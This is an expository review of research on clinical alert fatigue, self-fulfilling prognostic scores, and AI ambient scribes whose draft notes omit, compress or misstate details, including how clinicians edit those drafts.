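Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue: overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, and desensitisation, in which their response to a particular alert fades with repeated exposure. They analysed about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City received between January 2010 and June 2013.

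Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept them for each 5-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. A clinician who averaged three more reminders per visit than a colleague would therefore accept them about a third as often. The number of patients a clinician saw made no significant difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further.

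The results did not support desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and later in the season more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are too few to rule out a slow decline, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of other reminders a year. The overload results compare clinicians with one another, so differences in their patients may partly explain the pattern. But those results are consistent with a more recent study, *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, which examined an unsuccessful trial of alerts suggesting that clinicians stop certain drugs. Each extra alert in a visit roughly halved the odds that the clinician would act.

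Later studies have found more signs of change over time. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,152 physicians in Singapore from the day their hospital introduced an alert about urinary catheters left in too long. Physicians dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. The average time they took to deal with an alert fell from 5.9 seconds for their first to 2.4 seconds by their sixtieth.

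To study habit, Wang and colleagues gave each physician a score that started at zero and changed after every alert:

new habit = old habit + α × (response − old habit)

Wang and colleagues gave each physician a habit score that moves toward 1 after each dismissed alert and toward 0 after any other response. A parameter, α, sets how fast the score changes. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.65, and acting on the next alert lowers it only to 0.59. When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. Wang and colleagues conclude that dismissing alerts makes physicians more likely to dismiss later ones.

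The dismissals could also have explanations other than habit. The score is roughly an average of a physician's past responses, with recent ones counting most, so it would also predict dismissals by someone who had a consistent reason for them. The alert came back every time a physician opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. A doctor who opened the record to check a potassium level could reasonably close the alert and leave the catheter for later. Someone who has seen the same text 59 times also doesn't need six seconds to read it.

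In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) analysed 2.7 million drug alerts shown to 993 doctors in Seoul over 18 months. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the prescription and did not interrupt the doctor's work. The override rate began to rise in month 12 and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. The number of alerts also rose around the same time, so doctors may have overridden a larger share because they were seeing more alerts, not because they had used the system for longer.

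Clinicians can come to accept fewer alerts even when alerts are rare. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports on 44 physicians in Taiwan whose software flagged only 2.28% of prescriptions. Their acceptance rate fell from 72% to 51% during 2023 and then levelled off. Wang and Baiocchi recommend comparing experienced users with first-time users in the same period. None of these studies did this, so a change in the alerts or the patients could explain some of the decline.

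Clinicians may also learn something useful from repeated alerts. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* evaluated an alert for patients with bacterial sinusitis. Before the alert was introduced, 7% of patients received the best antibiotic treatment, compared with 30% afterwards, and the alert fired less often over time. Prescribers may have learned the guidance and stopped triggering the alert, although a seasonal fall in sinusitis would also have reduced the number of alerts.

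### Fatigue or a justified lesson

If most alerts are poor, a clinician who learns to dismiss them is responding to their actual quality. To separate this from fatigue, we need to know whether the clinician still responds when an alert is right. As with presets, the overall override rate can't show this. In the septic shock example, two clinicians could both override 86% of alerts but catch very different numbers of the 160 true cases. One who acted on a random 14% of alerts would catch about 22, while one who glanced at every patient and acted on the 14% who looked most worrying would probably catch many more.

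*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* used patients' records to judge both the alerts and the responses. Only 7.3% of the alerts were clinically appropriate. Physicians responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts, and almost two thirds of those responses were to appropriate alerts. By a rough calculation, physicians therefore mishandled about half of the appropriate alerts and only about 2% of the others. They seem to have learned correctly that most alerts were not worth following, but then treated many appropriate alerts the same way.

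Repetition can also make an alert less informative. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about patients whose genes affect how they respond to certain painkillers. Clinicians became more likely to override with each additional alert. But many alerts appeared when a clinician was renewing a prescription, and if the patient had already taken the drug without trouble, the clinician had a good reason to continue it. Many overrides of the repeated reminders in New York may likewise reflect one considered decision about the patient. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of the repeats when they had overridden the first reminder for that patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it.

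Some clinicians dismiss alerts without feeling tired of them. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that because the hospital's alerts were ineffective, staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". Dismissing those alerts may be sensible, but clinicians who have stopped reading them may never notice if the hospital improves them.

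The evidence that better alerts get better responses is weak. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that removed irrelevant alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. But removing the alerts that pharmacists overrode most would lower the rate even if they treated the remaining ones as before. A better test would compare responses to the same useful alerts before and after the hospital removed the others.

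### When a score takes over the consultation

Clinicians find some risk information very hard to ignore. For *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty*, Burns, Shephard and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine general practitioners in Cornwall, four of them still in training. The doctors talked through three written cases in which the patient probably didn't need urgent care. The researchers then added a result that pointed to a serious disease: an early-warning score for sepsis, a cancer risk score, or a positive D-dimer, a blood test for clots. One patient, Mrs B, was breathless and anaemic from heavy periods. Another clinician had ordered her D-dimer, and the doctor had to decide what to do about the result.

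Before seeing these results, the doctors had planned to manage the patients without hospital admission or urgent referral. Afterwards, the consultation focused on the unrequested result. One doctor said the likely diagnosis had not changed, but "it still changes how you feel about the consultation". The doctors felt they had to either act on the result or justify their inaction to the patient, colleagues and anyone who later reviewed the record. Some described ordering tests or referrals they did not think the patient needed.

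Others put the result in context. One went through the measurements behind the sepsis score and noted that the patient's blood pressure might always be a little low. Another questioned whether anyone had validated the score for general practice. One doctor said they dismissed such results, comparing them to the many pop-ups on their screen.

These accounts support treating a red score as a default in the wide sense, because the doctors had to do extra work to depart from it. But the study cannot show how often this changes care. It had only nine participants, and the interviewer already knew four of them. The researchers also wrote the cases so that the result would conflict with the doctor's judgement, and chose diseases too urgent for the doctor to wait and repeat the test.

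The physicians in Singapore, by contrast, usually closed the catheter alert within three seconds. Much of the difference is probably because sepsis is more frightening than a catheter that has stayed in too long, but repetition may explain some of it too. The general practitioners saw each result once and had time to talk about it, while the average catheter alert went to a physician who had received dozens of them. Neither study measured whether an unrequested sepsis score still takes over a consultation the hundredth time a clinician sees one.

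### How acting on a score changes the evidence about it

Clinicians and hospitals judge a score by patients' outcomes, but those outcomes can depend on how clinicians used the score. Suppose a hospital gives the same treatment to 200 patients with a serious illness. A score rates 100 of them as high risk and 100 as low risk. Fifty of the high-risk patients and ten of the low-risk patients die.

The treatment is scarce and has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital stops giving it to high-risk patients because they may well die anyway. Among the next 200 similar patients, 80 in the high-risk group and ten in the low-risk group die. Thirty more patients have died for lack of treatment, but the score now looks better at identifying who will die.

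A common measure of this ability is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.85.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. In their own hypothetical example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the patients with end-stage cancer whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

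They also prove a more general result for a simplified case, in which patients fall into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital starts reserving it for patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall. The change takes a useful treatment away from the poor-prognosis group if the hospital used to treat everybody, but gives one to the good-prognosis group if it used to treat nobody. The AUC can rise in both cases, so a hospital that monitors only the AUC could mistake harm for success.

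Checking calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks match actual rates, would reveal a change in the first example, where the score predicted that 50% of the high-risk group would die and 80% did. But a beneficial change can also worsen calibration, by preventing deaths that the model predicted. In the simplified case, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions match outcomes both before and after its introduction, the model has not improved treatment decisions. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients for whom the treatment made no difference.

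Updating the model can hide the harm. If developers retrain the score on the second group of patients, it will predict that 80% of the high-risk group will die, and the prediction will be correct as long as the hospital keeps withholding treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, whose predicted chance of survival is 9%. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Such patients therefore go without it and die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival.

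Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which a useful alert looks inaccurate because clinicians acted on it. In the earlier septic shock example, if prompt treatment prevented shock in half of the 160 patients with true alerts, only 80 of the 1,140 alerts would come before an actual case. The alert would then appear to be right 7% of the time instead of 14%. Clinicians would see about 13 apparent false alarms for each true one, and could learn to ignore the alert because acting on it had prevented shock.

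Both kinds of feedback could mislead a clinician who is trying to learn from experience. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that self-fulfilling predictions get in the way of appropriate learning. In the example of the 200 patients, a doctor who joined the hospital after the change would see 80% of high-risk patients die, and might conclude that they were beyond help. That conclusion would be mistaken even if the doctor remembered every outcome correctly, and it could continue to affect the doctor's judgement at a hospital that did not use the score. This remains a theoretical possibility, because these papers analyse models and hypothetical cases, not clinicians' beliefs.

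The most reliable way to find out whether a score helps is to give it to randomly chosen clinicians or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients treated without it, as both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend. For models that learn from their own results, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction that they would do badly. Clinicians could learn from those patients too, but a hospital that follows its score strictly will have very few of them.

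## What prefilled notes emphasise, shorten and leave out

A prefilled note reads like a complete account of the visit, so the clinician has to remember what happened to notice that something is missing. With a risk score, the clinician already knows that one number leaves out most of the case.

### From conversation to draft

Suppose a patient talks for several minutes about being breathless, then adds, "My calf's been a bit sore since that long flight, but it's probably nothing." An ambient scribe turns this into a draft note in roughly five steps, although a language model may do all but the first at once.

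Transcription converts the audio into text and labels the speakers, so if a patient points to the calf and says it hurts "here", the transcript doesn't record where. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used scribes, and some of them had started saying such locations aloud for the microphone. Doctors also left worrying thoughts unspoken to avoid alarming patients. If a doctor suspects a clot but doesn't mention it, the draft will omit it. Mishearing can also reverse a finding. Rebecca Andrews, a physician quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, points out that "do" and "don't" sound very similar.

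The software then selects the parts of the transcript that belong in the note. The review *For the record* separates selection from transcription, which requires fidelity to the spoken words, because leaving things out requires judgement. The software could easily omit the calf pain at this stage, since the patient mentioned it once and played it down.

The software then sorts what remains into sections. Many notes follow the SOAP format, which has four parts: the patient's account (subjective), examination and test results (objective), the assessment, and the plan. Lawrence Weed introduced the format in 1968, as Chen, Leung and Bajra recount in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*. Sorting can separate details that matter mainly in combination. If the draft lists the sore calf under muscle and joint symptoms and the flight under social history, it omits nothing,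 but a reader no longer sees the two together.

Prefilled notes may replace the patient's words with clinical ones. A sore calf may become "leg discomfort", which could equally mean an aching knee. Or it may become "myalgia", which means muscle pain and so makes a clot seem less likely. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six AI scribes used in primary care. All six left something out at least once, and three produced generalisations.

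The assessment summarises the case in a line or two, such as "three weeks of breathlessness, likely heart failure". Chen and colleagues describe the assessment and plan as the most used section of a note. Many readers may therefore never see a symptom, such as calf pain, that is recorded only earlier in the note.

Software that drafts from a chart has far more text to select from than software that drafts from audio. The hospital stays in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) had about 580 sentences of notes each. Much of this text is repetition, because staff copy passages from one note to the next. Lin and colleagues found that the number of times a sentence recurred was almost useless for predicting whether clinicians had included its content in their own summary of the stay, even though repetition can make a sentence look more important.

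### Elevation and compression

Selective elevation means giving some details of a case more prominence than others through their position, wording or repetition. Every note does this, if only because some detail has to come first, but researchers can measure whether a detail is more prominent in the draft than it was in the conversation or chart.

Compression shortens a case by merging, generalising or omitting details. One test is whether two patients who gave different accounts could end up with the same note. If a patient with a sore calf and a patient without one both get "three weeks of breathlessness", the first patient's note has left out the calf pain.

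Neither involves a false statement, which distinguishes them from plain error and fabrication:

| Change | Relation to the patient's words | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Accurate but more prominent | Calf pain after a flight opens the note |
| Compression | Accurate but less detailed | "Some leg discomfort", or no mention of the leg |
| Plain error | Contradicts them | "Denies calf pain" |
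| Fabrication | Has no basis in them | "Calf red and swollen" |

A reviewer who checks each sentence of a draft against the recording will find errors and fabrications, but can miss undue emphasis, because the sentence is still accurate, and omissions, because there is no sentence to check. Omissions also seem to be more common than fabrications. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 fabrications.

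Physicians also choose what to emphasise and shorten when they write summaries, and they don't always do it better than AI. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, reviewers rated the AI summaries more complete than the physicians' own (3.69 compared with 3.25) and often found them more neutrally phrased. Neutral phrasing avoids steering the reader, but it can also keep an important detail from standing out.

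The main difference is what the person signing the note knows. A doctor who writes a note and leaves out the calf pain has usually heard about it and judged it unimportant. When software leaves it out, the doctor who signs the note may never have made that judgement.

A scribe also can't compress a detail that was missing from its source. One of the Toronto doctors discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. The cancer was the reason for the conversation, but it did not appear in the scribe's note. If nobody mentioned it aloud, the omission was not compression, but the note was still badly incomplete as an account of the patient.

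### Three hard cases

In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied 47 first-year medical students at Yale who wrote a note about a simulated patient, then revised it after seeing an AI scribe's note on the same visit. Only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave the duration of symptoms in the chief complaint, the line that states why the patient came. The other 39 may have given it further down, where it was less prominent, or the scribe may have left it out entirely when condensing the case.

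The chief complaints that the students wrote got slightly worse after they saw the AI notes. Raters found 21 fully acceptable before revision and 16 afterwards. This is weak evidence that the students picked up the scribe's habit, because the result was borderline significant (P = 0.05) and was one of ten comparisons. Even if the scribe had no effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one P value of 0.05 or lower about 40% of the time.

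A draft note that turns a hedge into a fact is wrong, even if it drops only one word, as when "could be heart failure" becomes "heart failure". If the doctor mentions heart failure and a clot as possibilities and the draft gives only "possible heart failure", that is compression rather than error, because the remaining statement is accurate. Both kinds of draft may mislead the next reader.

AI-drafted summaries can leave out diagnostic uncertainty in practice. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 hospital discharges in which physicians used AI-drafted text in 57% of their final summaries. According to TechTarget, the drafts' omissions included competing diagnoses, and physicians thought some details needed more emphasis. The physicians rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. But they were the patients' own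 doctors, and a doctor who already knows about a competing diagnosis is less likely to be misled by its omission than one who has only the summary.

**Replacing the patient's own words with a medical term** may change little, as when "sore calf" becomes "calf pain". But "calf tenderness" means pain that a doctor finds by pressing on the calf, so if nobody pressed on it, the draft records an examination that never happened. A correct term can also give a detail more weight. If the patient reports waking up gasping for air, "paroxysmal nocturnal dyspnoea" is a reasonable translation, but doctors learn that term as a sign of heart failure, so it suggests that diagnosis more strongly than the patient's words did.

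A single line in a draft can combine several of these changes. When a Toronto doctor's patient mentioned heartburn in passing, the scribe listed it as the primary diagnosis. The scribe gave the remark too much prominence and fabricated a diagnosis, since the doctor had apparently not made one.

### Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians

Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared AI and human notes in a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five simulated primary care visits with actors as patients. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, then wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from AI, scored them on ten domains of quality, each worth up to five points.

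EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that human notes scored higher on average than AI notes in every case. The gap was largest for a visit about back pain with background noise, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. Human notes averaged 42.2 and AI notes 34.8 for a chest pain visit in which both speakers wore masks, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a nurse's follow-up of a patient with heart failure. The differences were not significant in the two visits with accented speech.

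AI notes scored lower in all ten domains, which included accuracy, succinctness, synthesis and freedom from hallucination. The largest gaps were 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organisation and 1.03 for usefulness (HealthDay, 2026). The gap in thoroughness is consistent with the scribes compressing too much, and poor organisation can affect which details stand out. But the scores don't show which details the scribes dropped or favoured.

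The noisy visit also strongly affects these averages. Its gap of 23.5 points is more than two points per domain, compared with less than one in the chest pain and heart failure visits. Only one visit had background noise, so the study can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the case.

Standardised recordings make the comparison fair in one respect, since every note-taker heard the same words, but they also remove much of what happens in a clinic. The clinicians had not met the patients and could not see them, which probably made their notes worse than usual. They also had no waiting room full of patients, so they may have taken more care. Doctors who use scribes learn to speak their examination findings aloud, which a fixed recording doesn't allow. The study also tested unedited drafts, not the notes clinicians would have signed. Federal Practitioner adds that the researchers'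 contracts prevented them from interpreting results for particular vendors, so a hospital can't use the study to choose a scribe.

A small study of real appointments had the opposite result. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair from the same outpatient appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. The clinicians wrote their notes during normal work, so AI notes may score higher than hurried notes but lower than careful ones. The difficulty of the visits also matters. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* used deliberately challenging simulations and found lower quality than other researchers had reported from clinics.

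### What shorter summaries lose

Quality scores depend on raters' opinions. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) measured loss more directly, by comparing how well models identified patients with heart failure when trained on full notes or on summaries. Language models summarised each of 64,734 hospital admission notes in three ways. The notes averaged 412 words, and the three types of summary averaged 262, 195 and 87 words (36%, 53% and 79% shorter).

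The models were good at ranking patients with heart failure above the others when they used full notes (average AUC 0.939). Using summaries instead lowered the AUC by 1.2% to 4.0%, and the shortest summaries lowered it the most. A second measure, which depends more on how many flagged patients really have heart failure, fell by about 3% to 8%.

These small losses don't mean a clinician could safely read the summary instead of the note. The researchers trained each model on the type of text it would later read, so the models could learn whatever clues the summaries kept. The test also covered only heart failure. Dropping every mention of calf pain from a summary would have almost no effect on the result, because calf pain is a weak clue to heart failure.

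Losing a crucial detail can barely change a model's score, even when the model is tested on the right disease. Suppose 50 patients in a large group have a clot in the lungs, and calf pain is the only good clue for two of them. With the full notes, a model ranks those two above everyone without a clot. If the notes leave out the calf pain, it ranks them above only half of the patients without a clot. The AUC falls by 2/50 × 0.5, or 0.02, for example from 0.94 to 0.92. This loss of about 2% is within the range that Oss Boll and colleagues found, but the notes no longer include the only reason to test those two patients for a clot.

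OmitEHR looks for individual omissions instead of measuring an average loss. Lin and colleagues used 5,000 hospital stays for which clinicians had written the summaries themselves, before language models were in wide use. They trained a model to estimate, for each sentence in a patient's record, how likely a clinician would be to include its content in the summary. When an AI system drafts a new summary, OmitEHR takes the 100 highest-scoring sentences from the record, and a language model checks which of them the draft doesn't cover.

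Two clinicians reviewed the top ten flagged omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries to judge whether they were clinically meaningful. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 per summary, compared with 3.32 for a method in which a language model judged each sentence's importance. Both clinicians confirmed an average of only 2.84 per summary, so they often disagreed about what mattered. Still, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both confirmed.

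The flagged sentences included no decoys, so it is unclear how often the reviewers would have confirmed a trivial omission. No one searched the full records for omissions that OmitEHR had missed. OmitEHR might well miss the calf pain, because it learns what clinicians usually include, and a sore calf usually has nothing to do with why a patient is in hospital. The calf pain matters here because of the flight and the breathlessness, but OmitEHR seems to score each sentence largely by itself, since letting it take the rest of the record into account raised its AUC only from 0.825 to 0.828.

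### Different versions of one case

An omission matters most if it changes what clinicians do. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The MedPerturb Dataset* with 100 written cases and two AI-generated versions of each. For the first, an AI doctor questioned an AI patient that could use only the facts in the original case. For the second, a language model turned the patient's answers into a third-person summary. Medical students decided whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed resources such as tests or a referral. No student saw two versions of the same case.

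With the summaries, students were over 30% more likely to recommend managing at home than with the original cases, and 20% less likely to recommend tests and other resources. They also agreed with one another less. The dialogues shifted their recommendations in the same directions.

This experiment is direct evidence that AI-generated versions of a case can change decisions, but the summarising may not be the cause. The AI doctor asked short questions until it was confident of a diagnosis, so any fact it did not ask about could disappear before the summary, whereas the instructions for the summary prohibited any change in content. The AI patient also used everyday language, which may have made some illnesses sound milder. The experiment cannot separate the effects of missing facts and changed wording. It also had no correct answers to judge decisions against, so the students may have ordered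 too many tests when they read the original cases. All 36 participants were students, and experienced doctors might have noticed missing information and asked about it.

To isolate the effect of emphasis, researchers would have to keep every fact in a note and change only the facts' position or wording. The emergency department study described earlier comes fairly close, because a brief mention of heart failure in a note written by staff made physicians less likely to test for a clot. But those notes differed in content as well as emphasis.

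### Writing as part of reasoning

Having a draft at all may affect how a clinician thinks, even if the draft leaves nothing out. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that clinicians who summarise a visit are also working out what matters and testing their hypotheses. If software writes the summary, they may do less of this.

One of the Toronto doctors said that, while typing, they would notice that a note looked short and realise they still had a group of questions to ask. Similarly, a doctor typing notes on a breathless patient may get as far as "no leg pain or swelling" and realise that they haven't asked. If a scribe writes the note, they may not notice the gap until the patient has gone home.

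Writing may also help doctors remember. Five of the 17 doctors reported weaker recall of their patients when they used a scribe. One could normally get the whole picture from rereading an old note within 15 seconds, but not from the scribe's notes. The doctor suggested that writing might fix a visit in memory, or that the scribe's notes might be laid out less helpfully. Only the first explanation supports the view that writing is part of reasoning.

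A counterargument is that typing competes with listening. Ten of the 17 doctors thought they listened better with a scribe, and 12 reported a lighter mental load. Two said they noticed more body language, so a doctor with a scribe might see the patient rubbing the calf. Some also explained their reasoning to patients aloud so that the scribe would record it. If speaking helps doctors reason as much as writing does, these doctors may have lost little by letting the scribe write.

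Both sides rely mainly on what doctors say about themselves. Huang and colleagues recruited volunteers in late 2024, and 12 of the 17 had used a scribe for less than six months. Nobody tested their memory or counted the questions they asked. Patients' ratings provide a partial check on the claim about attention. In Harvey (2026), a scribe reduced the time clinicians spent on notes but did not significantly change patients' ratings of how well the clinician had listened. This counts slightly against the reply, although patients can't easily tell whether a doctor has noticed a clue.

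The Yale study found no clear loss of quality in the sections of students' notes that required the most reasoning. But the students had written their own notes before they saw the AI's, so they had already done the thinking that a scribe might replace. A more relevant experiment would have two groups of doctors see actors playing patients, with one group using a scribe and the other typing their own notes. Each actor would mention a sore calf once, in passing. Researchers could count how many doctors in each group asked a follow-up question. A week later, they could test what the doctors remembered before letting them reread the note.

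The two views are compatible, since a scribe could help doctors gather information while giving them less practice in organising it. The effect may also depend on experience. A doctor who has seen hundreds of breathless patients probably knows what to ask without a half-written note as a prompt, whereas a trainee may learn those questions partly by writing notes. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that trainees show they can write a good note before they start using a scribe, though they acknowledge that the long-term effects are unclear. Among the Yale students, 10 of 47 thought that regular use might make it harder for them to learn to write good notes.

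## What clinicians correct in a prefilled note and what stays in the record

Once a clinician signs a draft note, it becomes part of the patient's record and other clinicians rely on it. Reviewing the draft is the main chance to add a symptom the scribe left out, such as a sore calf, or to remove a diagnosis that nobody made. Researchers can study this step more closely than most effects of decision support because hospitals can keep both the draft and the signed note for comparison.

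### How the comparison works

Software compares the draft with the signed note and marks every word the clinician inserted, deleted or replaced. Suppose the draft reads "some leg discomfort, heart failure" and the signed note reads "left calf pain since a long flight, possible heart failure". The software marks one replacement and one insertion. Researchers then read the changes in context and label them, here as a more specific symptom and a less certain diagnosis.

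The comparison doesn't show why the doctor made either change. The doctor may have said "possible" during the visit and found that the scribe had dropped it, or may have become less sure of the diagnosis afterwards.

Unchanged sentences are harder to interpret, since the clinician may have agreed with them or signed in a hurry without reading them. If the draft leaves out a symptom, such as calf pain, and nobody notices, comparing the draft with the signed note will not reveal the omission.

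### What clinicians changed at Irvine

Much of the detailed evidence comes from the University of California, Irvine, whose clinics used two commercial AI scribes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. The researchers found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, grouped them into 713 edits, and labelled each edit by its content. An edit could have several labels, so the percentages of edits with each label add up to more than 100%.

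| Content of the edit | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "One pump" of an epilepsy drug became "500 mg" |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% | "Epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | An earlier visit to a kidney specialist added |
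| Social circumstances | 17.8% | "Lives with spouse" added |
| Certainty | 4.1% | "Due to" became "likely due to" |

These shares describe edits and can't be read as error rates, because Guo and colleagues did not have the recordings or check whether the draft or the edit was correct. Clinicians may change orders most often because the drafted orders are wrong, or because someone has to act on an order and a vague one causes problems the same day. A missing symptom doesn't cause such problems, so clinicians could easily overlook it. The researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged. The eight people who labelled the edits agreed only moderately, so small differences between the categories are unreliable.

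In some edits, clinicians restored detail that the draft had compressed, such as when a symptom started, which finger hurt, or how far a patient with heart disease could walk before becoming breathless. Other edits compressed the case further. Clinicians cut patients' own explanations, such as one woman's belief that her symptoms came from her thyroid condition, and shortened details about matters such as transport.

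Clinicians cut more than they added. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 pairs of draft and signed sections from Irvine. They used a dictionary that matches everyday health terms, such as "high blood pressure", with clinical ones, such as "hypertension". Both kinds of term became less common in the signed sections, everyday terms by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%. Only about 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted were swapped directly for clinical ones.

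Many of the deleted terms were probably repetitions, so these figures may overstate how much information the notes lost. But a clinician can still delete a detail that the scribe included. If a doctor deletes the calf pain, at least someone who met the patient has seen it in the draft and could judge whether it mattered.

### Why clinicians edit

For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians, nearly all of whom had used an AI scribe for more than 50 visits. Seventeen said they edited to protect the accuracy of the record. Twenty-five mentioned making the note precise enough for their specialty, 25 mentioned meeting billing or legal requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. The interviewers showed participants examples of common edits, which may have prompted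 some of these answers. Even so, a count of edits would be a poor measure of how many errors clinicians corrected, because they also edit for other reasons.

Some of the errors clinicians described were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. Another included a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come into the room with a message. Clinicians also said drafts could keep an early version of a patient's story even after the patient had corrected it.

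Several clinicians added negative findings that the scribe had missed. For example, a clot is somewhat less likely if a breathless patient has no leg pain. If the note leaves that out, the next doctor can't tell whether anyone asked about it.

Another common complaint was that drafts turned possibilities into facts. One clinician said that a diagnosis appeared as confirmed unless they explicitly told the patient that the tests were "to confirm" it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked for this pattern in 62,811 pairs of draft and signed sections by searching the text that clinicians had changed for 536 hedging terms, such as "likely" and "may". In 4,803 sections, clinicians replaced text that had no hedging with text that had some. In 3,135 sections, they removed all the hedging from the text they changed.

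Clinicians therefore added hedging more often than they removed it, but this may be weak evidence of how certain they wanted to be. The replacements were longer than the text they replaced, averaging 5.45 words per section compared with 3.8, and longer text contains more terms of every kind. The list of hedging terms also included words as common as "or" and "if". By a rough calculation from the totals, hedging terms rose only from 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words.

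Direct word swaps are better evidence of a change in certainty. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, the most common swap, and "likely" to "possible" 20 times. Neither reverse swap was among the ten most common. This supports the complaint that drafts were too definite, although 91 swaps are very few in a collection with more than 52,000 replaced sentences. Dermatologists' edits tended to make the text less certain, while endocrinologists' edits tended to make it more certain.

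Clinicians sometimes hedge even when they have little doubt. One specialist in the interviews had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. A later reader may take this as a reason to test for lupus again, even though the specialist had practically ruled it out.

### Differences between clinicians

Cho and colleagues also grouped 207 clinicians by how much they changed the number of everyday terms in their drafts and how often they left that number unchanged. Most (175) were moderate editors, who reduced the number by an average of 16.5 terms per section. Another 28 reduced it by an average of 133, which probably means they rewrote large parts of the draft. The other four left the number unchanged in every section they signed.

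Cho and colleagues instructed the software to find three groups, so the data don't show that clinicians fall into three natural types. The measure also misses some important edits. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 500 mg, or changing "has" to "denies", may leave the number of terms the same. The four clinicians may therefore have made some corrections, but it is unlikely that they edited much. (Each had signed more than ten sections.)

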